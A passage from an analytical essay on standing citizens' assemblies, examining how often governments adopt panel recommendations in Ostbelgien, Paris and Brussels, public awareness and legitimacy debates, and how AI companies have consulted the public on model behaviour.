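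Members have objected when they noticed a problem. After panel members and academic observers complained that a facilitator steered the discussion too much, the organisers heard all sides and found a replacement. Interviewees in *Annexe IV* recall that politicians pressed for a quick result and later told the citizens to take more time, and that the council insisted on deciding for itself how long to take. Even inexperienced members can resist open pressure like this, but they are less likely to question a helpful secretary whom they like and rely on.

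Outside observers are also a check, though the staff have some influence over them. In their 2022 report, written at the permanent secretary's request, Niessen and colleagues called the moderation of the second panel very professional. Their later paper is noticeably more critical of how the moderator handled the citizens' own points.

Limiting the secretary's term would reduce the staff's influence, but a part-time council would lose the experience it most needs. Less would be lost if the secretariat proposed twice as many experts as a panel can hear and noted where each one works and what they are likely to argue. The council would then have to choose among them, which it could do in one of its monthly meetings.

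## How often do governments act on the recommendations?

Politicians decide what happens to a panel's report. By its parliament's count, Ostbelgien took up 41 recommendations from its first four panels between 2019 and 2024, less than half of those proposed. Researchers who checked each recommendation from the first two panels found that politicians had accepted only 18 per cent unchanged. Both figures describe uptake, the share of recommendations that officials adopt or carry out, but they use different criteria for success. Neither shows what the authorities would have done without a panel.

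### One panel, five success rates

*Le Parlement de la Communauté germanophone comme laboratoire de participation citoyenne* (Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps, 2024) uses parliament's final reports on care and inclusive education to sort 45 recommendations by the response they received. Two people coded each recommendation separately, and the team discussed any disagreements. The study records whether politicians supported a recommendation, because it was too early to say what the authorities would carry out. Each row of the table adds another group to the row above.

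| What counts as success | Care (14) | Inclusive education (31) | Both (45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported unchanged | 2 (14%) | 6 (19%) | 8 (18%) |
| Also: supported with minor changes | 5 (36%) | 10 (32%) | 15 (33%) |
| Also: supported with major changes | 9 (64%) | 17 (55%) | 26 (58%) |
| Also: already exists, but officials saw room to publicise it better | 13 (93%) | 19 (61%) | 32 (71%) |

The care panel's success rate therefore ranges from 14 to 93 per cent, depending on the definition of success. The inclusion panel did slightly better than the care panel if only unchanged recommendations count, but much worse by the loosest measure. Parliament's own figure for the care panel, 7 out of 14, matches none of these rows.

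Minor changes kept the aim of a recommendation. For example, the care panel recommended that care homes adopt the Swedish Tubbe model, in which residents share in decisions, and the authorities agreed, but only for future projects.

Major changes to a recommendation could leave very little of the original. The panel's first recommendation was a German-style apprenticeship that would let pupils start training as care assistants from their tenth year of school. The authorities replied that they couldn't act without Belgium's other two language communities, and that the quality of training might suffer. They proposed instead to make it easier for people who already had a care qualification to train further. This counts as partial support, although several council members resigned over how politicians handled the apprenticeship proposal.

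Some institutions count even more generously. The European Parliament reports that EU initiatives dealt with 75 per cent of the measures proposed by the Conference on the Future of Europe, an EU-wide consultation that ended in 2022. That figure includes measures that an initiative covered only in part.

Recommendations for things that already existed are hard to classify. Officials can't credit a panel with a service they were already running, but if residents don't know about the service, the panel has still found a problem. For all four such recommendations on care, the authorities accepted that they needed to make existing services more visible or easier to use. On inclusion, they dismissed three recommendations, including one on support for self-help groups, because they thought existing policy was enough.

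The organisers could have prevented some of this, since nobody had briefed either panel on the region's powers or existing policies. The Citizens' Council has since decided to give new panel members an information brochure. The brochure can't have solved the problem completely. When parliament debated the later integration panel, José Grommes of the governing party ProDG said that much of what the panel wanted was already happening, BRF reported.

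With so few recommendations, small coding decisions also matter. In an earlier draft, Gebauer and colleagues counted 13 recommendations on care and no refusals. The published article lists 14, one of which, to let patients see their files without a doctor's permission, was refused. This raises the refusal rate from zero to about 7 percent.

### What is behind parliament's figure of 41?

The 41 recommendations come from a parliamentary report on the 2019–2024 term, which Mehr Demokratie summarises. Parliament adopted each one in full or in modified form, and either carried it out or reflected it in its decisions. Seven were on care, 20 on housing, and the other 14 on inclusive education or digital participation.

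The summary doesn't include the total number of recommendations from the four panels. The first two together made 45, and the housing panel made another 45, according to Mehr Demokratie's *45 ideas on the future of housing*. These three panels made 90, so the overall rate with the fourth included must be below 46 per cent. If the fourth panel made 30, for example, the rate would be 34 per cent.

An older version of the housing article, *45 ideas on the future of housing* (2022), describes the 20 recommendations that count as implemented. The publisher updated it after the panel finished. Some of the recommendations clearly changed the rules. The panel asked the region to restrict new holiday flats, and the region now requires a permit to create tourist accommodation. A new housing law also opened publicly subsidised homes to middle-income households.

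Others were still plans. The government intended to introduce an assessment of housing needs, and two recommendations on planning rules counted because a reform was due between 2024 and 2029. Without these three, the housing panel's rate falls from 44 to 38 per cent. The current version of the article no longer gives a total. Mehr Demokratie now notes that no official breakdown exists and that the government acknowledged in February 2026 that it had not yet implemented every recommendation.

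The report may also credit panels with decisions that had other causes. The care panel asked for attractive working conditions, and the report lists staffing standards and an average pay rise of about 12 per cent among the results. But the region was short of nurses and had good reason to raise their pay anyway.

Counting too early, by contrast, misses measures that governments adopt later. In Ostbelgien, the scholarship for nursing students was still only a plan at the closing debate on care in 2022, but it now exists. *From citizens to parliamentarians, and back* (Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps, 2022) dates parliament's final hearing on inclusive education to October 2022, but the government did not appoint the new advisory board for people with disabilities until April 2023.

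The one-year deadline for reporting progress is not always met either. The committee presented its opinion on the housing recommendations on 1 July 2022, so the next public session was due by July 2023, but it took place on 9 October.

### How schools came to ban smartphones

The best-known change to follow a panel's proposal is the ban on smartphones in schools, which took effect in 2025, too late for the parliamentary report to cover. Carnegie UK's short case study doesn't identify which panel proposed the partial ban in 2022 or which later panel argued for the total one. Judging by the dates and subjects, the fourth panel, on digital participation, probably proposed the partial ban, and the sixth, on pupils' emotional skills, which reported in November 2024, may have argued for the total one.

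This case is hard to score. The second proposal succeeded completely, but the first panel had wanted schools to keep some phone use. A strict coder would say the government rejected that compromise, while a generous one would say the panel got what it wanted and more. Counting both proposals as successes would record two successes for a single law.

The three-year gap also makes the panels' influence difficult to judge. The subject stayed on the agenda through an election and a change of government, perhaps partly because two groups of residents had raised it, but governments elsewhere acted without a panel. Any education ministry drafts from before 2022 would be the best evidence. If they already included a ban, the panels at most made it stricter or brought it forward. If the ministry first considered a ban after the 2022 report, the case for the panels' influence would be much stronger.

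### Paris: votes and results

The Paris council adopted all three of the first cohort's wishes in March 2023. The follow-up booklet that Ville de Paris published in July 2025 lists 38 of the separate requests within those wishes: 16 on reading, 10 on energy renovation and 12 on the street code. It marks each as done, in progress or not done, and describes the city's actions.

Those descriptions are much more mixed than the votes. The city signed a charter with representatives of building managers on renovating apartment blocks, and added €50,000 to the 2025 budget for replacing books. But it had suspended work with speech therapists in schools because it still had to recruit one. Members had also asked for a label to recognise managers who knew about renovation, and the city was going to study how to promote an existing certificate. More than two years after the vote, it was still designing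 a volunteer scheme to teach people about the street code.

The booklet includes some actions that the citizens probably didn't cause. Under their request to adapt parking to new forms of transport, it mentions the removal of 5,000 rental scooters, which followed a public vote in April 2023. It also reports that the city removed 589 parking spaces, mostly around pedestrian crossings. National law requires the removals around crossings by the end of 2026, although Paris aimed to finish a year early.

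The city department responsible for citizen participation wrote the booklet, so it has an interest in showing progress. Still, the descriptions are specific enough for an outsider to dispute. For example, readers can see that the scooters were removed because of a different vote, which they couldn't tell from a percentage alone.

### Why a Brussels success rate would mislead

Nobody seems to have published a count of what happened to all the Brussels committees' recommendations. Parliament and the government have to answer each one in writing, so someone could compile a count from the follow-up reports. It would be hard to compare with Ostbelgien's because in Brussels legislators have already voted down the proposals they dislike.

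Success rates are hard to compare when the number of proposals shrinks before the final decision. Suppose a Brussels committee discusses 30 proposals, its legislators reject 10, and the government carries out 15 of the remaining 20. The official success rate would be 75 per cent, although only half the proposals succeeded. A panel in Ostbelgien that sent all 30 to parliament and got the same 15 accepted would have a rate of 50 per cent. The Paris homelessness bill raises the same difficulty, because members and officials had reduced 43 recommendations to 20 measures before the council voted.

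Panels made up only of citizens can affect their own rate in the same way. Illness and absence disrupted the inclusion panel, and the remaining members didn't want to delete unfinished ideas from colleagues who were no longer there. Parliament refused nine of the panel's 31 recommendations, mostly because broader ones already covered them or they were largely symbolic. The nine included two for themed days and two for places to exchange ideas. Without those four, parliament would have supported 63 per cent of the recommendations in some form instead of 55, with no difference to what happened in Ostbelgien.

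### Which recommendations succeed?

Governments tend to adopt the proposals that suit them. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) followed 571 proposals from participatory processes in Spanish municipalities. A proposal's chances of being adopted depended strongly on its cost, how far it challenged existing policy and how much support it had within the municipality. The processes included participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend part of a city's money, so the results may not apply fully to panels chosen by lottery.

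Politicians accepted eight recommendations from Ostbelgien's first two panels unchanged, and at least six of these matched reforms they were already making or planning. Two were about training for teachers and school heads, and were in line with current education reforms and OECD advice. Another three were for better public information, including a chart showing who does what in inclusion services.

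In their draft, Gebauer and colleagues define impact as the ability to change or propose legislation that the authorities had not already introduced or intended to introduce. By that standard, most of the eight had little impact. In the published article, they are more cautious and write that it is hard to tell whether politicians were choosing the recommendations they liked. An idea can also be useful without being new, because a minister who already wants to change teacher training may find it easier to win over a reluctant finance minister with a panel's support.

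Politicians adopted some difficult proposals as well as easy ones. Care homes now have to run councils of relatives, and the disability advisory board is a new public body with its own legal status. A simple percentage counts each of these the same as a proposal to put an organisation chart on a website.

The third panel had a better opportunity to influence a law because the region was reforming its housing law. According to Gebauer and colleagues, it was the first panel whose subject matched the political agenda. While preparing the new law, the government explicitly assessed whether the panel's ideas were feasible. That is good evidence that it took them seriously, but the panel's influence is also harder to isolate, because the government might have written the same law anyway.

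### Does a duty to respond change decisions?

Gebauer and colleagues suggest two ways in which requiring governments to respond to a panel's recommendations could lead them to adopt more of them. Politicians may be reluctant to oppose a panel in public, and regular follow-up keeps them under pressure after the publicity has faded. Both explanations are plausible, but the available comparisons can't confirm either.

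The French climate convention, a one-off assembly, had only 12 per cent of its measures taken up unchanged, according to Democracy Technologies, compared with 18 per cent for the first two panels in Ostbelgien. That difference amounts to fewer than three recommendations out of 45. The French measures were also national climate policies, and probably much more expensive than most of what Ostbelgien's panels recommended.

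It is also hard to isolate the effect of a duty to respond by comparing bodies with and without one, because politicians who intend to listen are more likely to create that duty. El Herfi and colleagues conclude from their eight cases that impact depends heavily on political commitment and oversight. In Ostbelgien, the duty and the political commitment began at the same time, so either could explain a high success rate.

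The duty may also affect how politicians describe their decisions more than the decisions themselves. Under the decree, parliament must give reasons only when it doesn't follow a recommendation. A government that dislikes a proposal can praise its aim and do something else, which sounds better than a refusal. Politicians openly refused 10 of the first 45 recommendations but supported 11 with major changes. The final reports usually explained the changes, and some of the proposals were outside the region's powers, so these figures don't prove evasion.

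There is better evidence that the duty leads parliament to give reasons. Anna Stuers, the permanent secretary, has called parliament's explanations transparent, detailed and comprehensible. She works for parliament, but the reports do give reasons that citizens can dispute. One citizen accused politicians of "sheer unwillingness" on the apprenticeship proposal, arguing that other European countries had similar schemes. BRF reported that in the closing debate on care, Diana Stiel, a Vivant legislator, told colleagues not to hide behind the limits of their powers and to keep making proposals to the federal government.

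Giving reasons and keeping in regular contact may make a refusal easier to accept. The inclusion panel was told no, or that existing policy was enough, on 12 of its 31 recommendations. The care panel did better, but its follow-up led to resignations. During the inclusion panel's follow-up, when contact with politicians was closer, council members said they felt valued and heard. With only two panels to compare, the difference could also be due to the people involved or to how strongly a few members cared about apprenticeships.

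Researchers can't tell whether the duty changes policy unless they know what the government was already planning. Under the decree, parliament can accept a recommendation without explaining why or saying whether it had already intended to do the same thing. By contrast, the German city of Aachen's *Sachstandsbericht zur Umsetzung der Empfehlungen* (2025) has a separate category for recommendations that the city had already dealt with or was planning measures on.

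An example shows why this matters. Two panels make 20 recommendations each, and only the first government has a duty to respond.

| | With a duty | Without a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Already planned, and adopted | 9 of 9 | 4 of 4 |
| New, and adopted | 3 of 11 (27%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| All adopted | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

Nearly all of the duty's apparent 50% increase in uptake comes from the first panel having proposed more things that its government already planned. Ministries could prevent this confusion by filing a dated list of their plans before a panel meets. Officials would then find it harder to claim that they had always planned to do something, or to present an old plan as a response to citizens.

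A duty to respond can also change what citizens ask for. Ostbelgien's later panels, for example, explained their ideas better than its early panels did. If uptake rises over time, politicians may have become more responsive, or panels may have learned to ask for things politicians can easily accept. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to rate how demanding and how new each recommendation was, preferably without knowing whether the government acted on it.

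*Sustaining Influence*, by Velghe, Gebauer and colleagues, extends the tracing to five panels to find what leads politicians to adopt, change or dismiss a recommendation. The same response duty applied to all five panels, so comparing them can help explain why some recommendations succeed, but not what difference the duty makes.

An experiment could answer that more directly. Parliament could draw lots to decide which recommendations get the full procedure of public sessions and written reasons, and give the rest a short general reply. If the duty raised uptake from 30 to 45 per cent, detecting this reliably would take about 160 recommendations in each group. Roughly ten panels, making about 30 recommendations each, would supply both groups. At Ostbelgien's current pace that would take a decade, and half of the citizens' proposals would get a worse hearing than the decree now promises. Comparing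 several parliaments that introduced such a duty at different times could produce an answer sooner, provided they all recorded their existing plans in the same way.

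## Do people outside these bodies know and accept them?

Ostbelgien's parliament has to explain its decisions to a few dozen panel members, but those decisions apply to about 80,000 people. Some residents may like the idea of a lottery-selected council without knowing that their region has one. Others may approve of the council until it recommends something they dislike. Researchers have done plenty of work on whether Europeans like the idea, but very little on whether residents know about a real standing body. Most of what is known about how people react to unwelcome decisions comes from invented scenarios.

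### How many residents have heard of the council?

According to a March 2022 briefing from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, research in April 2020 showed that only half of Ostbelgien's population knew the model existed. This seems to be the only published awareness figure from outside Oregon. The briefing gives it in one sentence, without naming the survey or including its sample size or wording. The wording could matter a lot, because more people will say they have heard of something than can describe what it does.

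In April 2020 the council was seven months old and no panel had yet made a recommendation, so it is respectable that half had heard of it. In Oregon, 42 per cent of likely voters had heard of the citizens' review in the last week of the 2010 campaign. Awareness in Ostbelgien may have risen since 2020, as eight panels did their work, or fallen as the novelty wore off. The briefing described the 2020 level as too low and noted that regional media reported on the process only sparsely. Yves Dejaeghere, who co-wrote it, had helped to design the model, so he had little reason to make it sound obscure.

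The foreign press was much more interested, and The Economist, Der Spiegel and El País all covered the model. In *Le dialogue citoyen permanent et les élites régionales en Communauté germanophone*, a master's thesis on what the region's leaders thought of the dialogue, Küpper (2021) noticed the same contrast between wide coverage elsewhere and very little reaction at home.

In 2024, BRF reported that the dialogue still seemed little known. The organisers had held an information event one Sunday in the village of Hünningen, and just over three dozen people came. Thomas Förster, who chaired the council, had expected a low turnout and hoped for more people next time. The turnout is weak evidence about awareness, since many people could know about the council and still not want to attend.

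Word of mouth will be slow to make the panels widely known. One of the local leaders quoted in *Annexe IV*, the appendix to Küpper's thesis, expected former members to tell the people around them, but thought it would take at least a dozen rounds to change how residents relate to democracy. At one panel a year, the twelfth would meet in 2030. Roughly 240 people have served on the first eight. If each had told 50 others, with no overlap, the news would have reached 15 per cent of the region. Invitations reach more people, but they too have reached only a minority of residents.

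A new survey could provide a better figure. On 12 October 2026 the German polling company Forsa was due to start phoning 1,000 randomly chosen residents for the regional government, according to Ostbelgien Direkt's *Meinung der Bürger in Ostbelgien ist erneut gefragt* (2026). The interviews cover many subjects, including opportunities for participation, but the announcement doesn't mention the citizens' dialogue. Adding one question about the dialogue would measure awareness of it to within about three percentage points. This is the fifth round of the survey since 2011, so the government could track the figure in later rounds at almost no extra cost.

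Nobody seems to have published an awareness survey for the Paris assembly or for the standing bodies in Brussels, Vorarlberg or Toronto. Making the assembly known in Paris is probably harder than in Ostbelgien, because a Parisian is much less likely to know a member. The Paris assembly's three cohorts had about 300 seats in total, or one for every 4,500 registered voters, whereas about one in 330 people in Ostbelgien has served on a panel.

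Two other figures do not show that the public accepts the model. The unanimous vote in parliament, which the Bertelsmann Stiftung credits with giving the model a high level of legitimacy, measured the parties' support rather than the public's. The briefing also counts it as a success that over 9 per cent of the people invited were willing to take part, but the organisers cannot tell whether the rest were busy, uninterested or opposed.

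### Who likes the idea?

The broadest survey is *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition* (2023), in which Pilet, Bol and colleagues questioned more than 15,000 people in 15 Western European countries. They asked whether it would be a good idea for a group of randomly selected citizens to make decisions instead of politicians. No standing body in Europe has that much power, and people who reject the idea might still welcome a council that only advises. Some supporters may mainly dislike politicians.

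Support was stronger among people with less education, people who doubted their own political competence and people with anti-elite views. Highly educated people volunteer more readily, so the people who most like the idea of a lottery are among the least likely to accept an invitation. Education quotas help, but organisers rarely set quotas for distrust of politicians.

The same study included an experiment on whether support depends on the results people expect. Respondents became more favourable to citizens' assemblies when they learned that their fellow citizens shared their opinion on an issue. Part of the support for assemblies therefore comes from people who think an assembly would agree with them, and that support is likely to disappear the first time an assembly disagrees.

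In *Catching the Deliberative Wave?* (2023), Goldberg and Bächtiger showed people in Germany descriptions of hypothetical citizens' forums whose features varied at random, then asked how legitimate each one was. People tended to prefer advisory forums to ones that make decisions. This suggests that the modest powers of most standing bodies suit the wider public as well as the politicians who set them up.

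Local leaders in Ostbelgien were more divided about how much power the citizens should have. One told Küpper that the citizens' proposals should make politicians think but must never be binding, while another saw hardly any value in non-binding proposals. Küpper's respondents were politicians, officials and heads of organisations, some of whom had to deal with the panels in their work, so their views are a poor guide to what other residents think.

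### What happens when the government ignores a panel?

Outsiders seem to judge a panel largely by what the government does with its advice. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2023) reports an online experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. It compared decisions that politicians made in the usual way with decisions they made after hearing from a panel chosen by lottery. Political support tended to be higher than under the usual procedure when the government adopted all the panel's recommendations, and lower when it adopted none. A government that plans to ignore a panel may therefore keep more support by not convening one.

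Most governments adopt some recommendations and reject others. Suppose each adopted recommendation raises political support by *a*, each rejected one lowers it by *b*, and the government adopts a share *p*. The panel then increases support overall only if *a*/*b* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. Ostbelgien's politicians accepted 18 per cent of the first two panels' recommendations unchanged. If the public counted only those as adopted, each adoption would have to raise support by more than four and a half times as much as each rejection lowered it. If the public also counted recommendations that politicians supported with changes, *p* would be 58 per cent, and panels would increase support even if each adoption raised it somewhat less than each rejection lowered it.

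Few residents keep such a tally. They are more likely to hear about one recommendation that made the news, such as the smartphone ban or the row over apprenticeships for care assistants. The tally still shows why it matters how parliament presents a modified recommendation, and whether the citizens who wrote the original publicly agree that it is still theirs.

Participants in an experiment have also just read about the panel, whereas many residents have never heard of the real one. If knowing about a panel raised support for a decision by ten points, and only half the population knew, overall support would rise by five points. Similarly, a government that ignores an obscure panel will lose very little support, so a duty to respond puts much less pressure on politicians when nobody outside the panel is paying attention.

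Ostbelgien's parliament must give reasons when it rejects a recommendation. An experiment could measure how people outside the council react to a rejection that comes with reasons and a public meeting, and to one that comes with neither. If the reasons removed most of the backlash, the duty to give them would be valuable even if it never changed a decision.

### Do the members seem like ordinary people?

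*Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2024) examined why involving a panel can make a decision seem more legitimate to people who took no part in it. One plausible reason is that outsiders see the members as people like themselves. *It's Not Just the Taking Part that Counts* (Pow, van Dijk and Marien, 2020) found support for this in Northern Ireland, where people who thought a panel's members were like them also tended to see the panel as more legitimate. It isn't certain which causes which, because someone who already approves of a panel may be readier to identify with its members.

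*The Legitimacy of Representation* (Arnesen and Peters, 2018) reports an experiment in Norway that varied the description of who had made a decision. People were more willing to accept a decision from a group that resembled them, and also from one with expertise. A panel can offer some of both, since the lottery makes it resemble the population and the hearings give its members some knowledge. But the lottery and the hearings can't influence outsiders who don't know about them.

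The traits that outsiders want members to share with them may not be the ones organisers balance. A dairy farmer in the south of Ostbelgien may care more about whether a panel on land use included a farmer than about its average age. One of the leaders in *Annexe IV* complained of seeing the same faces even after a lottery. Another was glad that the members were probably people who would never have stood for election.

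The members outsiders see may also be less typical than the panel as a whole. Junius found that those who return for the sessions in parliament are mostly older, highly educated men. People who follow the dialogue through reports of those sessions could reasonably conclude that it resembles an ordinary committee. Parliament could pay members more for these later meetings, or choose the delegation by lot.

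### Would people accept a decision they dislike?

Public acceptance matters most among people who lose from a decision, because the winners seldom question the procedure. Experiments have to separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the result, and it is easy to make the wrong comparison. The invented scores in this example show how acceptable people find a decision, from 0 to 10.

| Who was involved | People who like the decision | People who dislike it |
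|---|---|---|
| Parliament alone | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Parliament, after a panel's advice | 7.5 | 4.5 |

Using a panel raised acceptance among the losers by half a point, but their acceptance stayed below the middle of the scale. A panel can therefore make opponents more accepting of a decision that they still don't find acceptable. The three-point gap between winners and losers in decisions with a panel doesn't show this effect, which appears only in a comparison with decisions made without one.

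Respondents also lose nothing if they dislike an invented policy. Ostbelgien could run a more realistic test on its smartphone ban, which some parents and pupils presumably oppose. It could tell a random half of survey respondents that citizens' panels had asked for restrictions, tell the other half only that the ban exists, and compare the answers of opponents in the two groups. If 300 of 1,000 respondents opposed the ban, the survey could reliably detect a difference of about 16 percentage points, but would probably miss a small one.

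The eighth panel, on land use, may soon provide another case. If parliament restricts building because of the panel's recommendations, some landowners will lose money. They could object to the policy or to the right of 30 residents to propose it. Their choice would reveal more about acceptance than another question about citizens' panels in general.

### Should outsiders defer to a panel at all?

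The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks it would be wrong to expect the public to follow panels, even if people were happy to do so. *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) starts from the ideal that people in a democracy should be able to see the laws they live under as ones they could endorse on reflection. A panel's members change their minds as they learn and debate, as intended, so Lafont argues that their conclusions no longer reflect what the public thinks, even if the members were a perfect sample at the start. She argues that asking everyone else to adopt those conclusions without going through the reasons is asking for "blind deference".

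Suppose a panel of 30 votes 20 to 10 for a new road. A resident who was not there can't tell which side they would have joined after hearing the evidence. The majority may have shared the resident's values and known more, or it may have given more weight to things the resident cares little about. With an elected politician, the resident at least knows the party's programme and can vote against the party next time. One leader in *Annexe IV* similarly objected that members are unelected and so do not represent the population.

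Niessen and Reuchamps describe doubts that occasional deliberation can do much for democracy when it reaches so few people on so few issues, citing an earlier article by Lafont as one example. They note that other writers respond by arguing for permanent bodies. A permanent body can cover more issues, and Ostbelgien's panels have now dealt with eight. But permanence does much less to increase the number of people involved, and it doesn't answer the objection about deference, because each new panel still leaves out nearly everyone.

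Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, defends representation by lottery in *Open Democracy* (2020). Elections favour people with ambition, connections and confidence, so parliaments leave out many kinds of people and much of what they know. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance to serve, and rotation keeps any group from holding power for long. She also wants bodies chosen this way to be open to ideas from outside, and allows for referendums alongside them. Her supporters can add that voters already defer to parliaments on most laws, which few voters have read, and that one vote among thousands gives each voter little control.

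Lafont and Nadia Urbinati reply in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024) that an equal chance of power is not the same as equal power. Voters all have a say on the same day, whereas a lottery gives a say only to the few people it selects. The small size of the existing bodies supports this argument. With one panel of 30 a year, a resident of Ostbelgien has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of serving at some point in 60 years. For a voter in Paris, with 80 seats a year for people on the electoral rolls, the chance is about 0.4 per cent. A much larger system could improve these odds, but it is misleading to say that people take turns in bodies of this size.

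*Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?* (Warren and Gastil, 2015) defends a more limited kind of trust. Nobody has time to study every issue, so people rely on friends, parties and campaign groups to tell them what matters. A panel without a stake in the result could be a better guide than most of these. I find this argument convincing for factual questions, such as what a measure would cost, but weaker for choices between values, where a resident has less reason to expect a stranger's judgement to match their own.

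Lafont sees a role for lottery-selected panels in challenging a prevailing opinion or drawing attention to a neglected problem, provided that the wider public then debates the issue and is free to disagree. Oregon's reviews came close to this, because voters got the panel's arguments and made the decision themselves. Ostbelgien's panels also leave the decision to others, so her objection applies to them mainly when politicians present a panel's view as the will of the people to cut a debate short. But a panel can start a wider debate only if people hear about it, and in 2020 half of Ostbelgien had not heard of the model.

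## Which features could carry over to a body governing AI behaviour?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all asked members of the public how AI models should behave, and have reached far more people than a citizens' council could seat, but none seems to have turned these exercises into a standing body. The most useful features to borrow are probably a separate council that chooses the questions and a duty to answer each recommendation with reasons, because the companies have so far controlled both the questions and the responses. Joint drafting may work even better for chatbot rules than for a city bill, since people can try out a draft rule before they agree to it.

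### What the companies have tried

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. Participants voted on statements and added their own on the online platform Polis. The process produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes, and Anthropic condensed the results into a constitution of 75 principles (Anthropic, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how researchers then trained a model to follow it.

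In some areas, this model gave less biased answers than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, according to Landemore in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. It was a research model, but *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. Landemore notes that a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from outside experts and the model itself, but not from the public.

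OpenAI began in 2023 by giving grants to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of consulting the public. It later formed an internal team called Collective Alignment. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes that team's main exercise. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between five and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest.

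The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it sounds. OpenAI chose the prompts. It also trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so the model's rankings may sometimes have matched people's for reasons unrelated to the Spec. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

Meta's community forums look more like citizens' panels, because the participants talk to each other. The first, in 2022, brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* covers a later one, in which 1,545 people in four countries considered how chatbots should treat their users. In November 2025 Meta and five other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, consulted 503 people in India and the United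 States about AI agents. Participants were wary of agents that handle risky medical or financial tasks, but more open to them if the user gives final approval, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026). Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says academics and non-profits checked the briefing materials for balance. Meta hopes the forum will be a blueprint for further discussion, but its summary includes no commitment to act on the results.

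Two other exercises are meant to recur. Anthropic plans to repeat its late-2025 survey of 51,993 Americans, and the Collective Intelligence Project announced in *Democracy and AI* that its Global Dialogues, which Meta and the AI company Cohere have drawn on, would become "standing global infrastructure" in 2026. Repeated surveys can show how opinion changes, but respondents don't study a question together and can't demand an answer. In Anthropic's survey (2026), only 15 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. This low trust is a good reason for a company to let someone else run the process.

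### Proposals for a permanent body

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for measuring how much power a company or government gives to a democratic process:

- **Level 0:** the company decides alone.
- **Level 1:** the public process informs the company, which interprets the results as it likes.
- **Level 2:** the process produces a finished rule, which takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance.
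- **Level 3:** the company can't veto the rule if it is feasible.
- **Level 4:** binding processes start automatically under set conditions.
- **Level 5:** democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes.

They put both Anthropic's 2023 exercise and Meta's forums on AI at level 1.

Ostbelgien's panels meet on a schedule fixed by law, a feature that appears only at level 4 of this scale, but their recommendations are no more binding than those at level 1. A company could likewise promise regular panels long before it accepts binding recommendations. Level 2 would be a bigger step because a recommendation would become a rule if the company did nothing, whereas nothing changes if Ostbelgien's parliament ignores one.

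The law scholar Kevin Frazier makes the most detailed proposal for a standing body in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026). His "People's AI Constitution Council" would consist of 100 randomly selected Americans serving two-year terms. After three months of training, they would choose three constitutions for AI models from a pool submitted by companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A developer that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would analyse the submissions and could recall the council if a constitution became outdated.

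The link to contracts would give developers a financial reason to comply, which no company exercise has offered. But choosing between whole documents is a crude way to express a view. A member who preferred one text on teenagers and another on politics would have to give up one of those preferences, at least until a later council amended the chosen text.

Others want a body that is independent of the companies. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's grant programme, thinks the companies have not followed through on their experiments and has asked Meta to make its forums a standing global institution. A month later, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, proposed a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written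 without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that civil society should write the rules, because only an independent founder can bind the powerful. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants assemblies to be part of international AI governance. These remain proposals, whereas the companies' exercises have at least had access to the people who edit the rules.

*Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025), an essay series from McGill University, argues for building deliberation into institutions. In one essay, Chwalisz argues that formal rules help an assembly continue when the government changes. The Paris assembly appears to have been at a standstill since 2025, which counts against this. Two other contributors warn against using AI to simulate citizens instead of asking them. AI companies would be especially tempted to do this, since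 they could do it cheaply with their own models.

*AI and Democratic Publics* objects to relying on lotteries and deliberation. It argues that people usually get what they want from politics by organising, and that a panel of individuals who meet briefly leaves out the groups that bargain and compromise year after year. Its best example is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States, which doctors, patients and donor families argued about for a decade before they reached a version that most of them could accept. The essay accepts that occasional deliberation can supplement this kind of politics, but not replace it.

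The strength of this objection depends on the rule. Few organised groups care how long a chatbot's answers are, but parents' associations and child-safety charities care a great deal about how it treats teenagers. They could easily reject a text that 50 strangers had written without them. A panel could reduce this risk by giving such groups a formal role, as Vorarlberg does when it asks organisations to test the council ideas they would carry out.

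*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that assemblies are good at setting values in advance and reviewing conduct afterwards. They lack the speed and expertise needed to diagnose a technical fault or choose an emergency response. A standing body could still set the limits within which staff may act in an emergency.

### Who picks the questions, and for how long

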